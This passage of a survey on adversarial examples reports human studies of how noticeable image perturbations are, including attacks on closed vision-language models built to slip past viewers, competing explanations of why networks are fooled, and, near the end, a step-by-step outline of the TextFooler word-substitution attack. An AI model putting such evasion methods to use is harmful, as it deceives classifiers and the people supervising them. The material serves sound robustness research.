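SIP-AT, Redgrave and Czajka's variant of adversarial training, removes the perturbation from the parts of each training picture that matter most for recognising the object, so that the network can still learn from fine detail there. During testing the attacker may change every pixel. SIP-AT improved accuracy on unaltered pictures and at small budgets, but an existing method, friendly adversarial training, did slightly better than the version with human outlines at every budget. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets deserve more attention wherever a human operator supervises the system, because the operator has a fair chance of noticing a change of 8 levels.

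Zhao and colleagues found much lower detection rates for M-Attack-V2, their attack on closed vision-language models. Viewers saw 50 photographs in random order, half of them attacked, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". At a budget of 8 levels, they labelled 27.4 per cent of the attacked photographs and 6.9 per cent of the clean ones "perturbed". At 16 levels, the figures were 42 per cent and 2 per cent.

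The false alarms matter because they show how cautious the viewers were. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of picture apart from their readiness to answer "perturbed". It measures the ability by

d′ = z(share of altered pictures flagged) − z(share of clean pictures flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell the pictures apart. Zhao and colleagues' averages give a d′ of about 0.9 at 8 levels and 1.9 at 16. In the usual model, viewers with these values would pick the altered picture from an altered-clean pair about 73 and 90 per cent of the time. Many of the 58 per cent of attacked pictures that escaped at 16 levels may therefore have looked slightly odd to viewers who were reluctant to say so. The changes were often inconspicuous, but they were not undetectable.

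Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks with the same budget of 16 levels. They showed ten people 40 pictures each, told them that half were altered, and asked them to choose the 20 that seemed most altered. In fact, all 40 were. The viewers chose 84 per cent of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, 32 per cent from M-Attack-V2 and 30 per cent from M-Attack. These rates only rank the attacks, because choosing 20 pictures out of 40 forces the average to be 50 per cent. The ranking partly reflects how much of the budget each attack used. M-Attack changed pixel values by about 8 levels on average, and AnyAttack by about 14. But SSA-CWA changed them by about 15 and viewers still chose its pictures less often than AnyAttack's, so the arrangement of the changes must matter too.

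Dutta and Zhang found an even larger difference between attacks. They showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of pictures, each a photograph and an attacked copy. Viewers could answer that the left picture, the right picture, both or neither looked attacked. Half the copies came from Dutta and Zhang's own attack, which can change values inside its patch by any amount. The other half came from a version of PGD confined to the patch, which could change values by at most 16 levels. Viewers identified the PGD copy 94.5 per cent of the time and the copy from Dutta and Zhang's attack 4.2 per cent of the time. The patch covered 14 per cent of the picture, and their attack made ResNet-50 answer "toaster" 99.5 per cent of the time.

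| Study | Viewers | Task | Largest change | Altered pictures identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | 330 people | Judge single pictures, with several versions of each | 8 levels | Over 80% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups | Judge single pictures, half of them altered | 8 levels | 27.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups | Judge single pictures, half of them altered | 16 levels | 42% |
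| Dutta and Zhang, PGD patch | 28 people | Compare the original and the copy | 16 levels | 94.5% |
| Dutta and Zhang, own patch | 28 people | Compare the original and the copy | No limit | 4.2% |

The two results at 8 levels, over 80 and 27.4 per cent, come from studies with quite different designs. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had seen examples of what to look for and saw several versions of the same bird, so they could learn what a clean copy looked like. Bird photographs also often have smooth, blurred backgrounds, which hide little of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues' viewers judged photographs of more varied subjects, and M-Attack-V2 used only about 6 of its 8 levels on average. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed.

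Comparing a copy with its original should make changes easier to find. It probably helped Dutta and Zhang's viewers with the PGD patches, but it didn't help with patches designed around masking. Viewers could also call both pictures clean, which kept the lower rate down, since forced guesses would have been right half the time. In all these studies, people knew some pictures were altered and looked for them. Someone scrolling past a photograph without that warning would presumably notice less.

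Sometimes the person making the perturbation wants the picture to keep its quality. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *AN h-SPACE BASED ADVERSARIAL ATTACK FOR PROTECTION AGAINST FEW-SHOT PERSONALIZATION*, alter personal photographs to prevent anyone from using them to train an image generator to reproduce a person's face. They use PGD to increase the generator's error through the middle layers of its network, which represent a picture's content more abstractly than pixels do. Some earlier protective tools pushed the generator towards a fixed pattern, and Xu and colleagues warn that traces of the pattern may remain visible in the protected photograph.

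### Attacks without a pixel budget

Some attacks drop the limit on pixel changes and try to make large changes look natural, for example by giving a wall a different colour, so that people might not notice them. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks on 346 people. After passing tests of colour vision and comprehension, each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

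An ordinary significance test cannot show that attacked pictures look real. It may fail to find a difference merely because there were too few viewers. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the two kinds of picture differ noticeably. An attack passes only if the data rule out both a gap above 0.2 points and a gap below −0.2, where the gap is

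average rating of real pictures − average rating of attacked pictures.

All six attacks failed. The table also shows how often each one fooled the target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | What it changes | Network fooled | Rating of attacked pictures | Rating of real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole picture | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colours of regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
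| Natural Color Fool | Colours of regions, using realistic palettes | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Details, through an image generator | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Details, through an image generator | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Most of the picture, through an image generator | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

AdvPP came closest to passing, but its gap of 1.1 points was still more than five times the permitted margin. It also fooled the network least often. Natural Color Fool fooled it most often and received the lowest ratings from viewers. People who saw pictures from AdvPP or ACA became less sure of the real photographs too, and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. The target network's robustness probably made the attacks harder, because a less robust network might have been fooled by subtler changes.

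Automatic measures of image quality would have been misleading. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one score, Natural Color Fool scored best. GPT-4o's ratings were closer to people's for four of the attacks, but it recognised only 29 per cent of AdvPP's pictures as modified.

### Whether unnoticed changes influence people

People might fail to notice a perturbation and still be influenced by it. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that people who saw an altered picture of a dog for 63 milliseconds could mistake it for a cat. Zhou and Firestone note that Elsayed's group designed the perturbations with human sight in mind, passing the images through models of the retina and the eye's blurring as part of the attack.

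*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) began with a similar test. Thirty-eight people saw each picture briefly before a high-contrast pattern replaced it. They then chose between the true category and the attack's target category, such as dog or cat. The perturbation budget was 32 levels. For comparison, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their size but removed most of their effect on networks. Error rates were roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations.

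A change of 32 levels is easy to see, however, and may cover up useful detail. When another 50 people had unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, their error rate was still 13.5 per cent with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent with inverted ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that hidden detail may therefore explain part of the result.

Their main experiments avoided both brief viewing and large changes. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit and budgets of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and chose the version that looked more like a named category. Since both versions showed the same object, the object itself could not decide the answer. There were three designs:

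- In one, 389 people compared two versions of, say, a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
- In another, 396 people compared a picture perturbed towards a category it didn't belong to with a copy that carried the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- In a third, 389 people compared two pictures perturbed towards different wrong categories. They might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

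Each design has a weakness that another avoids. People might choose the sharper picture in the cat comparison, or respond to visible distortion in the comparison with a flipped perturbation. The omelette design rules out both explanations, because people's choices between the same two pictures changed with the category in the question. But its question sounds absurd, and people may have understood it in different ways.

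In all three designs, people chose the picture that the networks favoured more often than chance. Averaged over the budgets, the difference was about 3 to 5 percentage points in the cat comparison and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was already statistically reliable at a budget of 2 levels. At that budget, people in the omelette design chose the favoured picture 52 per cent of the time, while a neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

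A rate of 52 per cent is two more choices in a hundred than chance would give, in a task where people had no ordinary reason to prefer either picture. Even at 16 levels, people made few errors when classifying single pictures, so the result doesn't mean that they mistook an omelette for a cat. Inattentive answers would have pulled the rate towards 50 per cent, so the effect on attentive viewers may be slightly larger. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone might use such perturbations to nudge the choices of a large population, but they did not test any choice of that kind.

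### Whether people can guess the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone studied images with more visible manipulations. They recruited about 1,800 people for eight experiments, told most of them that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked participants to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Others were visibly altered digits, photographs and computer models of objects.

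When people chose between the network's label for a fooling image and a random label, they picked the network's 74 per cent of the time. In a harder version with 48 labels, 88 per cent of people matched the network more often than chance, and 90 per cent did when the question was simply "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks respond to some of the same visual features. They add that networks have to choose a label, whereas a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one.

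Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected to how Zhou and Firestone had counted agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. A person who guesses blindly has a 26 per cent chance of two or more matches and a 37 per cent chance of exactly one. A group of blindfolded guessers would therefore show

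26 + 37/2 ≈ 45 per cent agreement.

In the 48-label experiments, people matched the network on an average of about 10 per cent of the pictures, compared with 2 per cent by chance. None of the 335 participants matched it on half the pictures or more. Much of the agreement came from a few images, including a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like one.

In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues also showed people ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each, the network's label and three others. When the other labels were drawn at random, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. For other participants, the researchers chose wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, barely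 above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The network had over 99 per cent confidence in its labels, even though all these alternatives were available to it. In another experiment, agreement fell from well above chance to below it when the researchers replaced each image with a different one that the network gave the same label.

The objections weaken the claim that people broadly see what the network sees, but they are consistent with people being able to use colour or shape to rule out unlikely answers. They mostly concern visible patterns, and Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda. The evidence about subtle changes comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who found that these changes influence people, but far less than they influence networks.

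### When the attack changes what the picture shows

Researchers usually assume that a small perturbation budget leaves the original object recognisable to people. Bartoldson and colleagues began to doubt this while studying why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains far below 100 per cent.

They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on collections of 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. For perfectly realistic generated pictures, one of the laws has the form

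L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted this remaining loss into accuracy and found that it would level off near 90 per cent, however large the network and its training set. Even reaching the human level that they estimated would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

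To find out what was wrong with the last 10 per cent, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack at a budget of 8 levels. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then labelled the originals too, and each did at least 21 per cent worse on the attacked versions.

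Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. In most of the 727 invalid pictures, the object had become too unclear to recognise. The other 39 per cent were deceptive, meaning that most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Earlier work had found that perturbations made for robust networks fool people more easily than those made for ordinary ones, so this problem may be less common when the target has had no adversarial training.

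On average, the people labelled about 64 per cent of the 2,629 pictures correctly. If they would also have got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5 per cent.

People's estimated accuracy is close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predict. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid pictures, which no longer matched their labels, the estimate for people rose to 96.5 per cent and the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. They attribute part of the network's apparent failure to these pictures, but a large gap between the network and people remains.

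The human study had only three labellers, all from the research team, and used only CIFAR-10 pictures. Nobody labelled the attacked pictures that the network had classified correctly, so the 90.5 per cent rests partly on an assumption. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the figure doesn't show how people would do against perturbations designed to fool people. With so few labellers, the close match between the human estimate and the scaling laws could be partly a coincidence.

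## Why networks react to changes that people ignore

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why tiny perturbations change a network's answer, but they have not agreed on one. Some initially speculated that deep networks are so nonlinear that wrong answers lie scattered among the right ones. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks fail because they behave too much like simple linear models.

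### Many small changes that add up

In the earlier example of a three-pixel cat picture, the attacker moved every value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n values and weights of average size m, such a perturbation changes a linear classifier's score by

ε × m × n.

The budget stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with n. In a 224 by 224 colour photograph, n is 150,528. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget of one brightness level, or 1/255 of the full range, the score shifts by

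0.01 × 150,528 / 255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random instead, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n:

0.01 × √150,528 / 255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned perturbation therefore has almost 400 times the effect of the random one. In a two-class model that uses the standard logistic formula to convert scores into probabilities, a shift of 5.9 is enough to raise a label's probability from 5 to 95 per cent.

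This calculation explains why random noise does so little harm and why even simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks, which engineers build from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. They saw a conflict between ease of training and resistance to attack. Their evidence included the success of their fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear.

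Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images, and the slope changes at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its attacked copy. The two pictures lay in different regions, and the line crossed more borders than lines in random directions did. This rules out a network that is exactly linear between the two pictures, and the paper concludes that it falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. But neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, in which case the gradient at the original picture is still a useful guide. The slopes must change enough to affect attacks, because PGD, which recomputes the gradient at every step, beats the one-step method.

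More importantly, the calculation takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore, or why adversarial training makes a network with the same number of inputs harder to fool.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn such weights because they help with ordinary pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each picture:

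average of [ minimum over δ in S(x) of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the correct class is 0.3 on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5. Under attack the average becomes −0.2, so a feature that normally helps now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust.

To find out whether photographs contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all seemed to have the wrong label:

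1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training picture a target class. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. They used PGD to alter each picture until the network gave it the target label. The ℓ2 budget was equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 levels.
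4. They labelled the altered picture with its target class. To a person, the training set now contained cats labelled "deer".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly in the random version and 43.7 per cent in the next-class version, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data. Guessing would give 10 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9, 64.4 and 96.6 per cent.

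The next-class version gives stronger evidence, because everything a person can see in its training pictures is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned only from the visible content would call a test cat a "deer" and score close to zero. Only the perturbations could have taught the network to use "deer" correctly, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of deer.

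The researchers also tried to remove the fragile features from the training pictures. They made new pictures that reproduced the originals' internal activations in an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures classified 85.4 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 48.2 per cent under attack at half the budget used above. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original pictures gave only 4.5 per cent accuracy, and adversarial training gave 82.5 per cent. The training data therefore accounts for part of the vulnerability.

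Shared features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures would rely on the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features. When labels are random, the visible content is unrelated to them, so a network can learn something from even a faint trace. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random version but 6.8 per cent, below chance, after training on the next-class version. The next-class result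 of 43.7 per cent, though lower, is therefore the stronger evidence for fragile features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbations. He stopped training a network early, when it was 63.1 per cent accurate, and had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first had labelled wrongly, keeping the wrong labels. The new network was 49.7 per cent accurate on normal test pictures. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the leaked information is the useful features. For instance, if a network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the next network learns to associate green backgrounds with frogs, which is often correct.

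Nakkiran (2019) raised the most serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed PGD so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten others on the right one. With a budget of 8 levels, the resulting pictures fooled the first network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1 per cent of the time. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows how often the new network gave a test picture its correct label, and how often it gave the next label in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of the training pictures.

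| Source of the perturbations | Correct label | Next label in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring examples | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. These examples exploit what he calls bugs, which are quirks of a single network. Even when he used ordinary PGD, the visible content influenced the new network more than the fragile features did. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with a different budget and network.

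He also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile features. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier can withstand very large perturbations here. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed at perturbations about a ninetieth as large. When training stopped after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

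Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so fixing bugs would not be enough. Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that did not transfer were the ones from which a new network learned nothing. It also counts against Wallace's reading, because the labels again matched the original network's predictions, yet the new network did not recover what the original had learned.

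In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues questioned how useful the fragile features are. They built one set of CIFAR-10 pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly fragile ones. They trained networks on these sets in four ways, three of which, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, do not use labels. In the worst of the four cases, networks trained on the robust set reached 79 per cent of the accuracy achieved with ordinary pictures, while those trained on the fragile set reached 31 per cent. Li and colleagues call fragile features shortcuts that are mainly useful when training with labels. This narrows the original claim but does not refute it, because most of the attacked classifiers learned from labels.

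### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

Other explanations are based on the number of pixel values in an image, regardless of what the network has learned. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial problem in which two classes lie on separate spheres, one inside the other. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), they showed that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples when the spheres have many dimensions.

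The reason is an effect called concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier errs on one point in a thousand on a sphere of radius 1, and the errors form a cap around the pole. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is about 1.37 from the cap. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds a thousandth of it must reach almost to the equator. The distance shrinks to about 0.056, and half of all points are at least that close to an error. An error region of the same size but any other shape would be as close or closer.

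Ali Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year for images in general. They proved that adversarial examples are inevitable, even for a perfect classifier, if no class is packed too densely into a small part of the space. Natural photographs may break this condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. Later work found that a robust classifier can exist when each class occupies a small enough volume. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Adversarially trained networks and human vision are also evidence that at least partial robustness to small changes is possible on real pictures.

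### The size of a network's class regions

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of image space that a network assigns to one class, rather than the whole space. They call this class region a perceptual manifold and define it as the set of all possible images that the network puts in that class with more than 90 per cent confidence.

To sample the "cat" region, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel value valid. They stop as soon as the probability passes 90 per cent. They repeat this up to a million times to collect images that the network classifies as cats. If the network is an ordinary one, these images still look like noise to people.

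The main measure of a region's dimension is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4. One variance of 1 and three of 0.1 give about 1.6, because most of the spread is in a single direction. The table compares the participation ratios of class regions with those of natural photographs. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs, and CLIP matches images with written descriptions instead of using a fixed list of classes.

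| Network and pictures | Values per picture | Class region | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, LSUN | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the ordinary network's regions. For CLIP, a string of random letters had a region as large as that of "a photo of a bedroom".

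Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so a network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog must be close to it. They predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional regions that lie farther from a typical image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0 to over 70 per cent, although nobody had trained these networks to shrink their regions. The trend also appeared on ImageNet. Samples from a few low-dimensional regions of the most robust networks, such as one for deer with a participation ratio of 80, looked like the right animal.

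The participation ratio is only loosely related to robustness. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as in a network with no robustness at all. A high ratio also partly results from the short distance between noise and the images a network accepts. Random noise varies in every direction, so if a network accepts noise as a cat after a slight change, the samples still vary in nearly every direction. A region defined by a confidence threshold has the full number of dimensions in every network, and the participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across them.

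The causal claim rests on a toy model, in which the class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For D = 3,072 the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. In the model, then, raising the dimension does bring the region closer. But with a budget of 8 levels, a perturbation's squared length is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so even the closest ellipsoid is usually out of the attacker's reach. Real networks' regions come much closer than that, for reasons the model leaves out.

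The study did not directly lower a real network's dimension and then measure its robustness. Adversarial training may change both, so the correlation alone does not establish the claim in the paper's title that robustness requires smaller regions.

### Features that share directions

The superposition account looks inside the network. A layer with d numbers can represent d features without overlap if each has its own direction at right angles to the others. Networks often represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The reading for feature j is then

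aⱼ + Σ aᵢ × (overlap of i with j),

where aⱼ is the feature's own strength and the sum covers all the other active features. An ordinary picture activates few features, so the sum stays small. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Three of them at full strength add at most 0.3 to the "cat" reading, but an attacker who nudges all 100 by only 0.05, with matching signs, adds 0.5. This is the linear explanation's arithmetic applied to features instead of pixels.

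In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes networks vulnerable. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. When most features were absent from most inputs, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, the evidence was only indirect. Adversarially trained versions had activations that were easier to break down into a few features each, and PGD attacks made the ordinary version activate 2.8 times as many features in its last stage. The researchers could not change superposition directly in a full-sized network, so they could not measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

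*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best perturbation against a small network can be predicted directly from the overlaps between features. PGD, a standard attack algorithm, found nearly the same perturbation, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0 and identical ones 1. When the networks had enough room to keep all the classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between networks when the input features were unrelated and each network arranged them differently, compared with 98 per cent when strong correlations forced the same arrangement on every network.

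The researchers then trained image classifiers whose last layer had to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a small number of values. With two values, the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the attacks' side effects on other classes. With ten values, the correlation was only 0.16, but the attacks still worked, so overlap in the last layer cannot be the whole explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this test did not examine features in earlier layers, where superposition may also matter. Stevinson and colleagues themselves conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

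### Where the explanations agree and differ

These accounts are largely compatible. A network may learn fragile patterns because they predict labels, store them in overlapping directions, and end up with regions for other classes that lie close to every picture. Small changes to the input then add up inside the network. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares shows that overfitting can produce the same weakness even when the data has no fragile features.

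The fragile-feature and superposition explanations predict different remedies. If fragile features are the cause, removing them from the training data should make an ordinary network robust, and it partly did in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. If superposition is the cause, the same feature can be safe in one network and fragile in another, so making a network larger should help even when the data stay the same. The two explanations also give different reasons why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under the first, the network loses useful information, which a larger size would not restore, while under the second it loses storage space, which a larger size might restore. If a network became highly robust while its class regions stayed as large as before, that would be evidence against Salvatore and colleagues' account.

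All the experiments described here used images or artificial data, not text. The linear calculation applies poorly to text, because a 20-word sentence has far fewer values to change than the 150,528 in an image, and an attacker must replace whole words or characters. Superposition applies more easily in principle. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using only 4,096 numbers, but they did not test whether this makes it vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work. They expect that a huge number of gibberish sequences would make a language model predict any given next word, and they cite a 2024 attack that used such sequences to get better marks from language models acting as graders. A reader would notice the gibberish at once, so that attack does little to explain why a model might change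 its answer when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

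## Film reviews with a few words replaced

An attack on a photograph can shift each pixel value by as little as one brightness level, but words are discrete, and nothing lies between "film" and "movie". The smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole character, and the smallest edit that keeps the spelling correct usually changes a whole word. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers, so an attacker with the model's parameters can compute a gradient. But a short step along that gradient leads to numbers that match no word in the vocabulary. The attacker then has to choose a real word, whose embedding may be too far away for the gradient to be reliable.

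Replacing one word can also reverse a review's meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews. One attack changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that called a film "hardly memorable", and the classifier's answer went from negative to positive. A reader might well agree with the new answer, in which case the attack changed the review's meaning and did not fool the classifier.

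Morris and colleagues point out that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, likewise note that the differences are usually obvious when the two versions are side by side. A text attack therefore cannot be undetectable in the sense used for photographs, unless it relies on invisible or look-alike characters. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks meant to preserve the look of a text, for example with slight misspellings, from those meant to preserve its meaning. Word substitution is of the second kind.

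### Rules in place of a pixel budget

In a word-substitution attack, lists of synonyms do much of the work of the pixel budget. Suppose a review consists of the words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and S(wᵢ) is the list of acceptable replacements for word i. The allowed set then contains every text

w′₁ w′₂ … w′ₙ, where each w′ᵢ is either wᵢ or a word from S(wᵢ).

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) builds each word's list of substitutes from the nearest words within a fixed distance in an embedding space. Other attacks use WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, or have a language model fill in the blank. The model's suggestions usually fit the sentence but may reverse its meaning, as when "a riveting story" becomes "a tedious story."

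Asking people to check every candidate would be slow and expensive, so attack designers use automatic rules. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that early rules counted edits, while later ones estimate the change in meaning. Morris and colleagues sort the rules into four kinds, covering meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They use Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" keeps the line grammatical but alters its meaning, while "Am I gonna compare thee" means the same as the original but looks suspicious.

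The usual measure of meaning is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v:

(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Ordinary word embeddings often put opposites close together, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Some also compare the altered text with the original using a sentence encoder, which produces one embedding for a whole sentence.

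### How TextFooler searches

The standard example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed as a simple baseline. It is a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. For each text, it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. This fall is the word's importance.
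2. Take the words in order of importance, skipping common function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the current word, list up to 50 of the nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding space.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence embedding too different.
5. Try the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any of them changes the label, keep the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the confidence most, and go on to the next word.

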